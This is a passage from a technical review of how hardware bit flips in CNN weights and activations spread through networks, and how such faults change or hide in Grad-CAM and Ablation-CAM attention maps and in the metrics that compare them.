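Activations are often larger than weights. The highest normal activation in any layer was below 45 in ResNet-50 but reached about 360 in VGG-16. An activation of 40 already has a 1 as its top exponent bit, and flipping it shrinks the value almost to zero. Flipping the second exponent bit from 0 to 1 instead gives 7 × 10²⁰. Other exponent bits therefore matter more for activation faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A protection scheme that guards only the top exponent bit would work for weights but miss most of the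 harmful activation faults in those two networks.

Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, extended the bit-by-bit test to 16 newer models, including transformers and image generators. They flipped the same bit position in many values at once and counted how many of the lowest bits could go unprotected. For ResNet-50, the count was 11 in FP16, 8 in BF16 and 24 in FP32, which is the whole mantissa plus the lowest exponent bit in each format, with a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy. For the most sensitive image generators, the count was only 6 in FP16 and 4 in BF16, presumably because a small error can spoil a picture without changing the ranking of classes. The paper describes its main test as flipping the bit in every value, but its closer examination of the threshold uses only 1% of values,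 so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

When Mubarik and colleagues flipped two or three adjacent bits, the highest one largely determined the damage. In the three models they tested with permanent faults, an exponent bit stuck at 1 could be very harmful, while one stuck at 0 was usually harmless.

In floating point, the sign bit only changes plus to minus, but in INT8 it also carries the largest amount. Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, built a bit-flipping circuit into an accelerator on a programmable chip and ran small ResNets on CIFAR-10. They flipped bits in the operands at rates from one computation in 500 to one in ten. Averaged over their tests of a 20-layer network, flips in the top bit changed 55% of answers, compared with 9% for flips two positions lower.

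Exponent width doesn't explain every difference in resilience between formats. *MPGemmFI* (2023) reports that across five models BF16 was 3.97 times less resilient than FP16, as expected. But it also reports that BF16 was 3.11 times less resilient than TF32, which has the same eight exponent bits and three more mantissa bits. Exponent bits make up 50% of a BF16 number and 42% of a TF32 number, a difference too small to explain a factor of three.

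### How the error spreads across feature maps

A filter uses each of its weights at every position in the image, so a fault in one weight disturbs a whole feature map. If the weight changes by Δw, each output changes by Δw times the input value that the weight multiplies there. The error is therefore a copy of one input feature map, scaled by Δw and, for a 3-by-3 filter, shifted by at most one cell. Where that input map is zero, as it often is after ReLU, the output stays correct. A faulty weight can thus create very high values that still follow the outline of an object, which affects how the disturbed feature map alters a heatmap.

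An activation fault starts at one position in one feature map. The next 3 × 3 convolution uses that value for 3 × 3 positions in every output map. If the filter moves one cell at a time (a stride of 1), a second convolution widens the affected area to 5 × 5 and a third to 7 × 7. The error is largest at the centre because more routes lead there. Within a single channel, three convolutions create 729 routes from the faulty cell to the 49 affected cells of an output map. Of these, 49 lead to the centre cell and only one to each corner, so with equal weights the error at a corner would be about 2% of the error at the centre. If the initial error is 10³⁷, even the corner error is easily large enough to swamp the signal.

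ResNet-50 has a 1-by-1 convolution before and after each 3-by-3 convolution. The 1-by-1 convolutions spread the error to all channels without widening the affected area. The final maps are only 7 by 7, so an error can cover all of them after a few layers.

Huang and colleagues count how many outputs of a convolution each kind of fault affects. Their formulas give the following counts for two typical 3-by-3 layers in a ResNet.

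| Layer | Outputs in total | Affected by one weight fault | Affected by one activation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 maps, 64 channels | 200,704 | 3,136 | 576 |
| 7 × 7 maps, 512 channels | 25,088 | 49 | 4,608 |

A weight fault reaches more outputs than an activation fault early in the network, but fewer late in the network. Any general claim that one kind is worse should therefore specify where the faults were. Geissler and colleagues found weight faults more harmful overall, whereas Fasfous and colleagues found activation faults more harmful in every test. The injection method probably explains part of this disagreement. The accelerator experiment flipped a weight only for some of the multiplications that used it, while a fault in memory corrupts all of them.

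Faults in real hardware can produce other patterns of corruption. According to *FAT* (2020), a permanently faulty unit may corrupt one entire channel or the same pixel in all channels, depending on how the chip assigns its work. *FT-CNN* (2020) arranges the outputs of a convolution in a grid, with blocks of input data as rows and blocks of filters as columns. It concludes that one fault during the calculation corrupts at most one row or one column.

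### What the layers mask or pass on

ReLU masks large negative errors by replacing them with zero, but Bacellar and colleagues show that a positive error passes through at full size if the correct value is positive. This asymmetry may explain why about four in ten flips of the most dangerous bit, the top exponent bit, did not change ResNet-50's answer in the FP32 results above. That bit is one of 32, so it receives 3.1% of random flips, yet only 1.8% of all weight flips changed the answer. When the affected weight is negative, the flip usually makes the sums very large and negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. The network then loses part of one feature map among many, which it can often tolerate.

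A huge positive error always survives max pooling, but an error that makes a value too small disappears if another cell in the block already held a larger value. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) notes that important features can vanish when max pooling follows a faulty addition, because a wrong value can displace the correct one. Average pooling dilutes errors. Averaging a 7-by-7 map divides an error in one cell by 49, which is enough to hide an INT8 error of 1.28 but makes no practical difference to an error of 10³⁷.

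AlexNet uses local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position. With AlexNet's original constants, an activation of one million becomes about 1, and larger values become even smaller. The correct values in neighbouring channels also shrink, so information is lost, but the outlier no longer dominates. Li and colleagues credit this step with masking errors in the early layers of AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet. In NiN, which does not use this normalisation, the failure rate was roughly the same in all layers.

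Modern networks mostly use batch normalisation, which during normal operation subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored spread. These numbers are fixed after training, so the layer only rescales an outlier. Batch normalisation still helps indirectly: when Fasfous and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with and without it, removing it raised the average failure rate from 29% to 60%. Without it, activations grew from layer to layer, so the INT8 steps had to be larger and each flip caused a larger error. That version was also less accurate before any fault (79% compared with 92%), which may have made its answers easier to change.

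*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) proposes capping activations at 6 before normalising them, so that outliers don't distort the stored statistics when a network trains with injected faults.

A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and ResNets use these connections throughout. An error already present in the input can therefore bypass layers that might have masked it. The skip connection also preserves the correct input when a modest fault occurs inside the block. If the fault produces an enormous value, however, that value dominates the sum and the preserved input has no effect.

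If one channel is still far too large when the final layer computes the class scores, the class with the largest weight for that channel gets the highest score, whatever the image shows. This would push many different images towards the same wrong class. Geissler and colleagues saw something similar with traffic-camera pictures, where weight faults most often turned other classes into "car" and activation faults most often turned them into "background". Mistaking an object for background is more dangerous, since a vehicle that relies on the camera might ignore a pedestrian.

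### Electromagnetic faults in four formats

The experiments so far mostly flipped chosen or random bits in software. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, corrupted a real memory chip with an electromagnetic pulse. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 in FP32, FP16, INT8 and 4-bit integers (INT4). The chip held only 4 megabytes, so they split each network's weights into chunks of that size and corrupted one chunk at a time, which gave 352 faulty networks. They then ran each faulty network on an ordinary graphics card with 4,096 ImageNet pictures.

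At the best probe position, one pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes in the chip, or roughly 600,000, which is far more damage than a single bit flip. In both floating-point formats, the accuracy of all three ResNets fell almost to the level of random guessing, whichever chunk was damaged. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in INT4 also had very low accuracy for every damaged chunk, and the paper leaves them out of its comparison of chunks. The table shows the accuracy for all three ResNets in INT8, ResNet-50 in INT4 and VGG-11 in all four formats. The last column, calculated from the number of weights, gives the share of the final chunk that the network filled.

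| Network and format | No fault | Front chunk | Middle chunk | Final chunk | Final chunk filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% | 79% |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% | 9% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% | 5% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 71% |
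| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% | 35% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% | 68% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% | 84% |

Breier and colleagues conclude that integers resist the pulse better than floating-point numbers and that INT8 offers the best balance. The results from the middle of VGG-11 strongly support this conclusion. A 4-megabyte chunk holds four times as many INT8 weights as FP32 weights, so the INT8 version had more weights at risk, yet it lost almost no accuracy.

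However, the pulse happened to do little damage to integers because it often set bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. In signed INT8 these patterns mean −1 and −2, on a scale that runs to −128, so the fault left a weight close to zero instead of making it extreme. In FP16, either pattern in the upper byte gives NaN. In FP32, the weights in one chunk went from a range of about −1 to 0.8 to a range of ±3 × 10³⁸. A pulse that set bytes to 10000000 would be a harsher test for INT8, since that pattern means −128.

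The paper also reports that damage at the front of the network is worse than damage at the back. The comparison is not quite fair, because the final chunk was often nearly empty. Among the INT8 ResNets, the two that still classified about half the pictures correctly had final chunks that were at most a fifth full. ResNet-18's was mostly full, and its accuracy fell to 6%. A front chunk also covers many small early layers, while a middle chunk of VGG-11 usually covers a few per cent of one huge layer. A ResNet clearly can't survive heavy damage to its early layers, even in INT8, but the results don't show how sensitive an early layer is compared with a late one of the same size.

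### Why studies disagree about layers and depth

Studies also disagree about how much the layer where a fault begins matters. Li and colleagues found that single faults in later layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet were more likely to change the network's answer, because normalisation masked many of the faults in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues cite the Ares study, in which the resilience of layers differed by a factor of up to 2,781, and another study that reached a different conclusion. In their own simulations of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the layer where the faults began made little difference to the size of the output error relative to the normal signal.

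Several properties of a layer can affect an error's impact in opposite ways. An error in an early layer passes through more of the network, where later layers may mask it or spread it further. Early layers also have fewer channels, so each channel carries a larger share of the information. The range of values differs between layers, so the size of an INT8 error does too. Studies also divide their faults among layers differently, which makes their rankings of layers hard to compare unless the fault, the format and the injection rate all match.

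The number format also affects the error rate a network can withstand. Huang and colleagues note that accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in Ares, but only above 10⁻⁵ in another study. They attribute this hundredfold gap mainly to different quantisation settings.

Depth raises a similar problem. Bacellar and colleagues model a network in which every layer adds a new squared error ν and multiplies the existing error by a gain λ. After L layers, the squared error is

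ν × (1 − λ²ᴸ) / (1 − λ²)

For 50 layers, this gives about 5ν if λ is 0.9, 50ν in the limiting case where λ is 1, and about 66,000ν if λ is 1.1. A layer that amplifies errors usually amplifies the correct signal too, and only the ratio between them affects the answer, so large error growth does not by itself make a deep network fragile. Huang and colleagues calculate that this ratio stays nearly constant from layer to layer, and their simulations roughly agree. In the accelerator experiment by Fasfous and colleagues, a 56-layer ResNet failed less often than a 20-layer one (22% compared with 29%), although the same flip rate put more faults into it.

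The constant-ratio result assumes that errors behave like ordinary random noise. That is reasonable for INT8, but the result would not hold for a single exponent flip that creates a value of 10³⁷.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training makes a network robust against adversarial images, pictures that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The network trains on such pictures along with, or instead of, the originals. Fasfous and colleagues found that this training made networks more vulnerable to hardware faults, even though faults and adversarial images both disturb the network's values. In INT8, it raised the average failure rate from 29% to 47% for ResNet-20 and from 22% to 43% for ResNet-56.

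They trace this to the INT8 scale. The adversarially trained networks had a wider spread of values, and in some layers the step between adjacent INT8 values was about seven times as large. If a step grows from 0.02 to 0.14, flipping the second-highest bit causes an error of 8.96 instead of 1.28. A larger step is harmful when a few extreme values stretch the range and typical values stay small. If every value in the layer also grew sevenfold, the relative error would be the same. The scales alone don't show which of these happened.

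To test the explanation, they trained the networks again with a stronger penalty on large weights. The steps in the convolutional layers returned to about normal, but the failure rates fell only to 40% and 36%. That closes between a third and two-fifths of the gap, so the scale of those layers is at most part of the cause. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that large batch normalisation parameters, which the penalty doesn't directly affect, account for the rest. Another possible cause is that adversarially trained networks have smaller gaps between their top classes, which would fit with their accuracy on ordinary images being about ten points lower. The penalty reduced failures from activation faults by about a quarter but slightly increased failures from weight faults.

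Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found a similar weakness with a different kind of fault. They trained a small three-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits and set a growing share of its weights to zero. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy earlier, and the gap became clear after about 20% of the weights had failed. A weight stuck at zero can't produce a huge value, and the network used floating-point numbers, so the INT8 scale can't explain the gap. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training places the boundaries between classes where weight changes easily disturb them.

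Their evidence is weaker than the accelerator results. They ran each test only five times, and at a 40% fault rate the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 70% with a standard deviation of 31 points. That network had also trained for five extra epochs (passes through the training data). Pruning, which removes the smallest weights to save memory, had no consistent effect. At the same fault rate, the network with 40% of its weights pruned kept 94% accuracy, while the one with 80% pruned kept 72%.

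## Computing the attention map of a faulty network

A fault whose effects reach the last convolutional layer produces wrong values in some of that layer's feature maps. A fault after that layer leaves the feature maps unchanged but alters how the network combines them into class scores. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM use both the feature maps and their influence on one class score, so either kind of fault can alter the heatmap. Several settings that hardly matter for a healthy network can determine what a faulty network's heatmap looks like.

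### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM first runs the network as usual and saves the feature maps of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise, because its filters respond to object parts and its feature maps still record where those parts are.

The user then picks a class c, whose score before softmax is yᶜ. For each cell of each feature map, the software calculates a gradient, the rate at which yᶜ would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. It does this in a backward pass, which starts at the score and works back through the network to the chosen layer. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives the weight of that map:

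αₖᶜ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏ is feature map k, i and j are the row and column of a cell, and Z is the number of cells, which is 49 for a 7-by-7 map. A positive weight means that higher values in the feature map would tend to raise the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative sums with zero:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ × Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object and located it less accurately.

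The result has the same low resolution as the feature maps. In a ResNet-50, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The software therefore enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells and produces the smooth contours in published heatmaps.

Normalisation isn't part of the formula, but it matters a great deal here. The popular heatmap library pytorch-grad-cam subtracts each map's minimum, then divides by the resulting maximum plus 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. Almost every heatmap therefore runs from 0 to 1, however large or small its original values were.

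In a ResNet-50, only average pooling and one layer of weights separate the last feature maps from the scores, so the gradient in every cell is the classifier weight divided by Z. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), uses the classifier weights directly. For such networks, the CAM map and the gradient-based map differ only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes.

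### A network with two feature maps

A toy network of this kind shows how a bit flip changes the map. It has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 4 at the top left, the second has a 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. Both classifier weights for the predicted class are 2. The feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Both Grad-CAM weights are 2/4 = 0.5, so the heatmap has a 2 at the top left and a 1 at the bottom right.

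Now one bit flips in the activation at the bottom right. In FP32, the number 2 has an exponent field of 128, or 10000000 in binary. Flipping the third-lowest bit of that field raises it to 132, which changes the activation from 2 to 32.

| | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two feature maps | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 8 |
| Score of the original class | 3 | 18 |
| Heatmap, top left | 2 | 2 |
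| Heatmap, bottom right | 1 | 16 |
| Normalised, top left | 1 | 0.125 |
| Normalised, bottom right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score of a rival with weights (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a rival with weights (0, 3) | 1.5 | 24 |

The peak moves to the opposite corner, but whether the network's answer changes depends on the other classes. A competing class with weights of 1 and 0 doesn't use the second feature map, so its score stays at 1 and the original class wins by more than before. If these are the only two classes, the network's confidence in the right answer rises from 88% to almost 100%. If the competing class instead has weights of 0 and 3, its score rises from 1.5 to 24, which is higher than the original class's 18, so the answer changes.

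The heatmap for the original class is identical in both cases, because the rival class's weights aren't used to compute it. A shifted map alone therefore can't show whether the network now gives a different answer.

### Ablation-CAM and corrupted values

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replace the gradient with a small experiment. They set one feature map to zero, run the rest of the network again and record the new score, yₖᶜ. The weight is the relative fall in the score:

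wₖᶜ = (yᶜ − yₖᶜ) / yᶜ

The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM.

One reason to avoid gradients is that they describe only the effects of tiny changes. VGG-16 has several layers between its last feature maps and its scores, and a unit in those layers passes back no gradient if ReLU has set it to zero. A corrupted activation can push many units into that state at once. Grad-CAM may then give little or no weight to the feature map containing that activation, even though removing the map would restore the score. Ablation directly measures the effect of removing the map.

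Ablation-CAM also works where no useful gradient exists. INT8 networks round their values, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

Wasim and colleagues give different reasons for using Ablation-CAM on the hunting-dog photograph. They write that gradients can be noisy and fail to capture how the network as a whole makes decisions, and that Ablation-CAM can help to judge whether a model is trustworthy. Their objections to gradients are weak for ResNet-50 if the map comes from the last convolutional layer. The path from that layer to the score is linear, so the gradient is exactly the classifier weight divided by 49.

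In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy also expect the two methods to perform about equally on ResNet-50. Using healthy networks, they kept only the most highlighted pixels in each picture and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, with 20% of the pixels kept, the average drop was 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, with 30% kept, the drops were 38.9% and 43.4%, a clearer advantage for Ablation-CAM.

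That test depends only on which pixels rank highest, and the two methods can still give pixels very different values. In the toy network, removing the first feature map lowers the score from 3 to 1, and removing the second lowers it to 2, so the ablation weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The normalised value at the bottom right is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 in Grad-CAM. After the flip, the weights are 1/9 and 8/9, and the top left falls to 0.016, compared with 0.125 in Grad-CAM.

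Ablation-CAM counts the enlarged activation twice, once in the feature map and again in the drop in the score. An error that makes one activation 16 times as large changes the ratio between the two corners by a factor of 256, compared with 16 in Grad-CAM. Avoiding gradients therefore doesn't make a heatmap less sensitive to corrupted values, and in a network like ResNet-50 it can make one bad feature map look even more dominant.

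If a fault pushes the score yᶜ below zero, dividing by it reverses the sign of every weight, and the map highlights the evidence against the class.

Ablation-CAM is also slow. On a ResNet-50, it needs 2,048 extra runs, one for each feature map, while Grad-CAM needs one backward pass. The fault has to be the same in every run. If an injector picks a new random bit each time, each feature map's weight comes from a differently damaged network.

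### Faults that leave no trace in the map

A classifier usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each class score. Suppose the biases in the toy network are all zero, which FP32 stores as 32 zero bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a zero gives 2. If the only fault is this flip in the bias of the rival with weights of 0 and 3, the rival's score rises from 1.5 to 3.5. The original class still scores 3, so the network's answer changes to the rival.

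Yet the fault doesn't change the feature maps or the original class's score and gradients, so Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM produce exactly the same map for that class as before. The normalised map for the rival class doesn't change either.

The CAM paper sets the output biases to zero because they have little effect on accuracy. This is reasonable for uncorrupted values, but a corrupted bias can change the network's prediction. *SNIFF* (2020) describes a 2017 attack by Liu and colleagues that makes a network misclassify by changing a single bias in a hidden layer or the output layer. An accidental flip is unlikely to hit an output bias, since ResNet-50 has only 1,000 of them among its 25.6 million parameters. Some heatmap methods, such as FullGrad, account for biases, but an output bias doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so a heatmap has no natural place to show it.

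Normalisation also hides faults that rescale every final feature map by the same factor. The heatmap is rescaled by that factor too, and dividing by its maximum cancels the change. A bit flip in the scale of an INT8 layer or in a shared exponent can have this effect. Mahmoud and colleagues tested flips in shared exponents. In a ResNet, though, the skip connection then adds values that the fault hasn't rescaled, so the cancellation is incomplete.

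With zero biases, a fourfold increase in the feature maps raises the original class's score from 3 to 12 and the second rival's from 1.5 to 6. The network still chooses the original class, but with only these two classes its confidence rises from 82% to 99.8%. A fourfold decrease can change the network's choice if the rival has a bias of 1. The bias doesn't shrink with the feature maps, so the original class's score falls from 3 to 0.75, while the rival's falls from 2.5 to 1.375. The normalised heatmap is the same before and after either fault.

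This cancellation fails only when the values become extremely small. If a flip divides the feature maps by 2³², the heatmap's peak is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the 10⁻⁷ that pytorch-grad-cam adds to the maximum when normalising. The normalised peak is then about 0.005, and the heatmap looks almost blank.

Subtracting the minimum can also hide an error. If a fault adds 8 to every cell of the second feature map, the Grad-CAM map rises by 4 everywhere and looks identical after normalisation. The scores become 19 for the original class and 25.5 for the rival class, whose weights are 0 and 3, so the network's answer changes. A bit flip in a bias of the last convolutional layer could have nearly the same effect, though cells that ReLU had previously set to zero would rise by less than the others.

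Desai and Ramaswamy's supplement includes an adversarial version of a photograph of a boxer dog that lowered VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" from 42% to 0.02%. The Ablation-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness, which is useful for locating the dog but a drawback for detecting whether the network has failed. This is a single example and involves an altered image rather than a hardware fault, but a map for the original class has the same limitation in both situations.

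### Which class and which layer

All the comparisons so far used the original class, but common software doesn't do this by default. If the user doesn't name a class, the pytorch-grad-cam code on Hugging Face computes the map for the class with the highest score in the current run. MONAI, a library for medical images, has the same default. If a fault changes the network's answer, using this default before and after the fault therefore produces maps for two different classes.

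Those maps can differ even in a healthy network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show a map for "tiger cat" that covers the cat and one for "boxer" that covers the dog. In the toy network with the flipped output bias, the peak would move from the top left to the bottom right under the default setting, although no feature map had changed. The rival class's map already peaked at the bottom right before the fault.

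Computing the map for the original class shows how the fault affected the evidence for that class. The map for the new class shows which regions support the wrong answer. Drawing both maps with and without the fault, four in all, makes it possible to separate the effect of the fault from the ordinary difference between the classes.

The choice of layer determines which faults can appear in the map and how. A fault in or before the chosen layer can change the feature maps. A fault after it can affect Grad-CAM only through the gradients, for example when a bit flips in a classifier weight. Earlier layers have finer grids and might show more precisely where an activation fault began. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that their ResNet maps were much worse at distinguishing classes in shallower layers.

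"The last layer" can be ambiguous. For VGG, the pytorch-grad-cam guide, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, suggests the final module of the convolutional part. In the standard PyTorch version, this is a max-pooling layer that outputs 7-by-7 maps, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the 14-by-14 maps before pooling. Max pooling removes some errors and keeps others, so the same fault could shift the attention map computed at one of these layers and not the other.

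Users can also give pytorch-grad-cam several layers, and it normalises each layer's map before averaging them. A fault that alters only one of four maps therefore has a limited effect on the average, however large the change in that layer.

### Faults in the backward pass

A fault can also affect Grad-CAM's backward pass, so the experimenter has to decide whether to apply it there. With a weight fault, the backward pass should use the same corrupted weight as the forward pass. If the experimenter restores the weight before the backward pass, Grad-CAM will combine a faulty forward pass with gradients computed from the original weight. This makes no difference for a fault before the chosen layer, because the backward pass stops at that layer.

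The natural way to simulate an activation fault is to corrupt the activation in the forward pass and add no errors to the arithmetic of the backward pass, although the corrupted activation can still change the gradients by switching later ReLU units on or off. GoldenEye worked this way when Mahmoud and colleagues published it, supporting backward passes but not error injection into gradients. This approach is reasonable for modelling a transient fault, or a faulty run that an engineer records and then analyses on a healthy machine, but it is a poor model of a permanently defective multiplier, which could corrupt both passes.

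A fault in the backward pass alone can produce the same heatmap as a fault in the network. Suppose the toy network's feature maps are correct, but a flip in the third-lowest exponent bit changes the Grad-CAM weight of the first feature map from 0.5 to 0.03125. The normalised heatmap then has 0.125 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, the same values that the corrupted activation produced earlier, but this time the score is still 3 and the answer is correct. Because the heatmaps are identical, the only way to tell the faults apart is to look at the scores or feature maps, or to repeat the backward pass on another machine.

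### Infinities and NaN

Some flips produce values that no heatmap can display. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) explains that flipping the top exponent bit turns 1 into infinity and any number between 1 and 2 into NaN. A bounded activation function such as the sigmoid turns 10³⁷ into 1, but a NaN stays NaN. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that, in two networks with bounded activation functions, such NaN values caused almost all the errors from that bit.

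NaN was also common in the electromagnetic experiment. Breier and colleagues found that one pulse turned about 1.3% of the weights in a chunk into NaN in FP32, and about 0.1% in FP16. They saw no infinities in FP32.

A NaN spreads more easily than a huge number. A huge weight has no effect where its input is zero, but zero times NaN is NaN, so one NaN weight turns nearly every cell of a feature map into NaN. The next layer uses that feature map to compute all of its own, and soon every class score may be NaN. The function that pytorch-grad-cam uses to find the highest score then returns the first class in the list. In ImageNet this is the tench, a freshwater fish, so the library would compute an attention map for "tench" whatever the photograph showed.

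Normalisation makes the problem worse. If one cell of the heatmap is NaN, the minimum is also NaN, and subtracting it turns every cell into NaN. If one cell is infinite, dividing by the maximum turns that cell into NaN and the others into zero. Converting NaN to an 8-bit colour has no defined result but often gives zero. The picture can therefore look like an ordinary heatmap in which no region matters.

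Replacing NaN with zero before drawing the map can be misleading, because the damaged feature map disappears from the sum and the rest may look healthy. It is better to draw no map for runs that produce NaN and to report how many there were. Leaving them out without saying so would make faults seem milder than they are, because these runs often have the worst damage.

### One colour scale or two

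Normalising each map by its own maximum can suggest a loss of evidence that never happened. In the toy network, the normalised value at the top left falls from 1 to 0.125 after the activation fault, although the actual value stays at 2. If both maps are divided by 16, the larger maximum, the top left stays at 0.125 and the bottom right rises from 0.0625 to 1. The fault has added false evidence at the bottom right without removing any from the top left.

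The same doubt applies to the hunting-dog picture. If each map had its own scale, the response to the dog may have weakened, or it may have stayed the same while the response to the foliage became stronger than it. These would be different failures, since in the second case the network still detects the dog. Printing the maximum value beside each map would help to distinguish them.

If the two maps share a scale and the faulty one contains a value of 10³⁷, the healthy one appears uniformly dark. A logarithmic scale can help, but separate scales, with each map's maximum printed beside it, are usually easier to read.

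Libraries can scale attention maps in opposite directions. MONAI's default normalisation maps the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0, while pytorch-grad-cam does the reverse, so comparing their outputs directly would suggest a large shift even in a network with no fault. Overlap scores and other numerical comparisons also need the original values, because the coloured images have only 256 levels and lose any change smaller than about 0.4% of the peak.

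## Measuring how far attention has moved

Papers often show an attention shift as two heatmaps side by side and leave readers to judge the difference by eye, which is unreliable. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) studied maps that predict where people look in a picture. They note that the brightest spots dominate visual comparisons and that people hardly notice small values. A single pair of heatmaps, such as the pair for the hunting-dog picture, also can't show how often maps shift, because the map for another photograph might have stayed the same. Finding out how common such shifts are requires turning each pair of maps into a number.

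### Overlap of the brightest cells

One way is to mark the same number of top-ranked cells in both maps and calculate the Jaccard index, the number of cells marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 14 by 14 map, the size that Selvaraju and colleagues used for VGG-16, has 196 cells. If the top 20 are marked before and after a fault and 12 cells are in both sets, each set has 8 others, so the union has 28 cells and the index is 12/28 = 0.43. Many papers call this index intersection over union (IoU). Others divide the number of shared cells by the number marked in each map, which gives 12/20 = 0.6 here.

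Two unrelated maps also overlap a little. If both sets of 20 cells were random, they would share about 20 × 20/196 = 2 cells, for an index of about 0.05. For k marked cells out of n, the chance level is approximately

k / (2n − k)

A score of 0.43 is therefore well above chance here. If the researcher had marked half the cells, unrelated maps would score 0.33, and 0.43 would mean very little.

Even this floor may be too low for real photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the eye-movement data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map from a different picture had a correlation of 0.20 with the correct map, compared with zero for a uniform map. Attention maps probably have a similar bias, so calculating the index between healthy maps of different photographs would also be useful.

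### Five measures compared

Suppose the healthy map has a value of 1 in a block four rows high and five columns wide, and 0 everywhere else. The object covers this block and the two columns to its right, 28 cells in all. The table compares three changes with an unrelated map:

- **Near shift:** the whole block moves two columns to the right.
- **Far jump:** the block's two left columns move ten columns to the right, and the rest stays in place.
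- **Spike:** the block stays in place, but one cell outside the object rises to 1,000, and the software then divides the map by its maximum.

| Measure | Identical maps | Near shift | Far jump | Spike | Unrelated map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, top 20 cells | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared distance | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.107 | 0.183 |
| SSIM, whole map as one window | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
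| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Share inside the object | 100% | 100% | 60% | 2% | 14% |

Mean squared distance is the average of the squared differences between corresponding cells in two maps. It registers changes in strength, so it depends heavily on how the maps were scaled. It also gives low distances to empty maps. If a fault wiped out the whole map, its distance from the healthy map would be 0.102, which is less than that of an unrelated map.

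Structural similarity (SSIM) combines the maps' means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

For values from 0 to 1, the usual constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Standard software calculates SSIM in a sliding window of 11 by 11 pixels and averages the results. This window covers most of a 14-by-14 map, but less than one original cell if the map has been enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The resolution can change the result greatly. When *Understanding SSIM* (2020) compares a smooth gradient with its mirror image, the structure part of the score falls from 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels to −0.90 at 16 by 16.

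SSIM also exaggerates differences in dark areas. Two uniform patches with values of 0 and 0.1 score 0.01, while patches with values of 0.9 and 1.0 score 0.99. Most of a typical attention map is dark, so a faint change in the background can lower the score a lot. Noise lowers it too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that SSIM is close to zero for uncorrelated maps, so a low score doesn't show that attention has moved to another object.

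Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the order from lowest to highest, then measures how well the two orders agree. Like the Jaccard index, it ignores the values themselves. This is useful when two maps have different scales, but it is a serious weakness when studying hardware faults, because an exponent flip can produce a spike like the one in the table. The faulty heatmap would show a single bright cell and almost nothing else, yet the rank correlation would be 0.97. Rank correlation also gives the order of the dim cells as much weight as the order of the bright ones.

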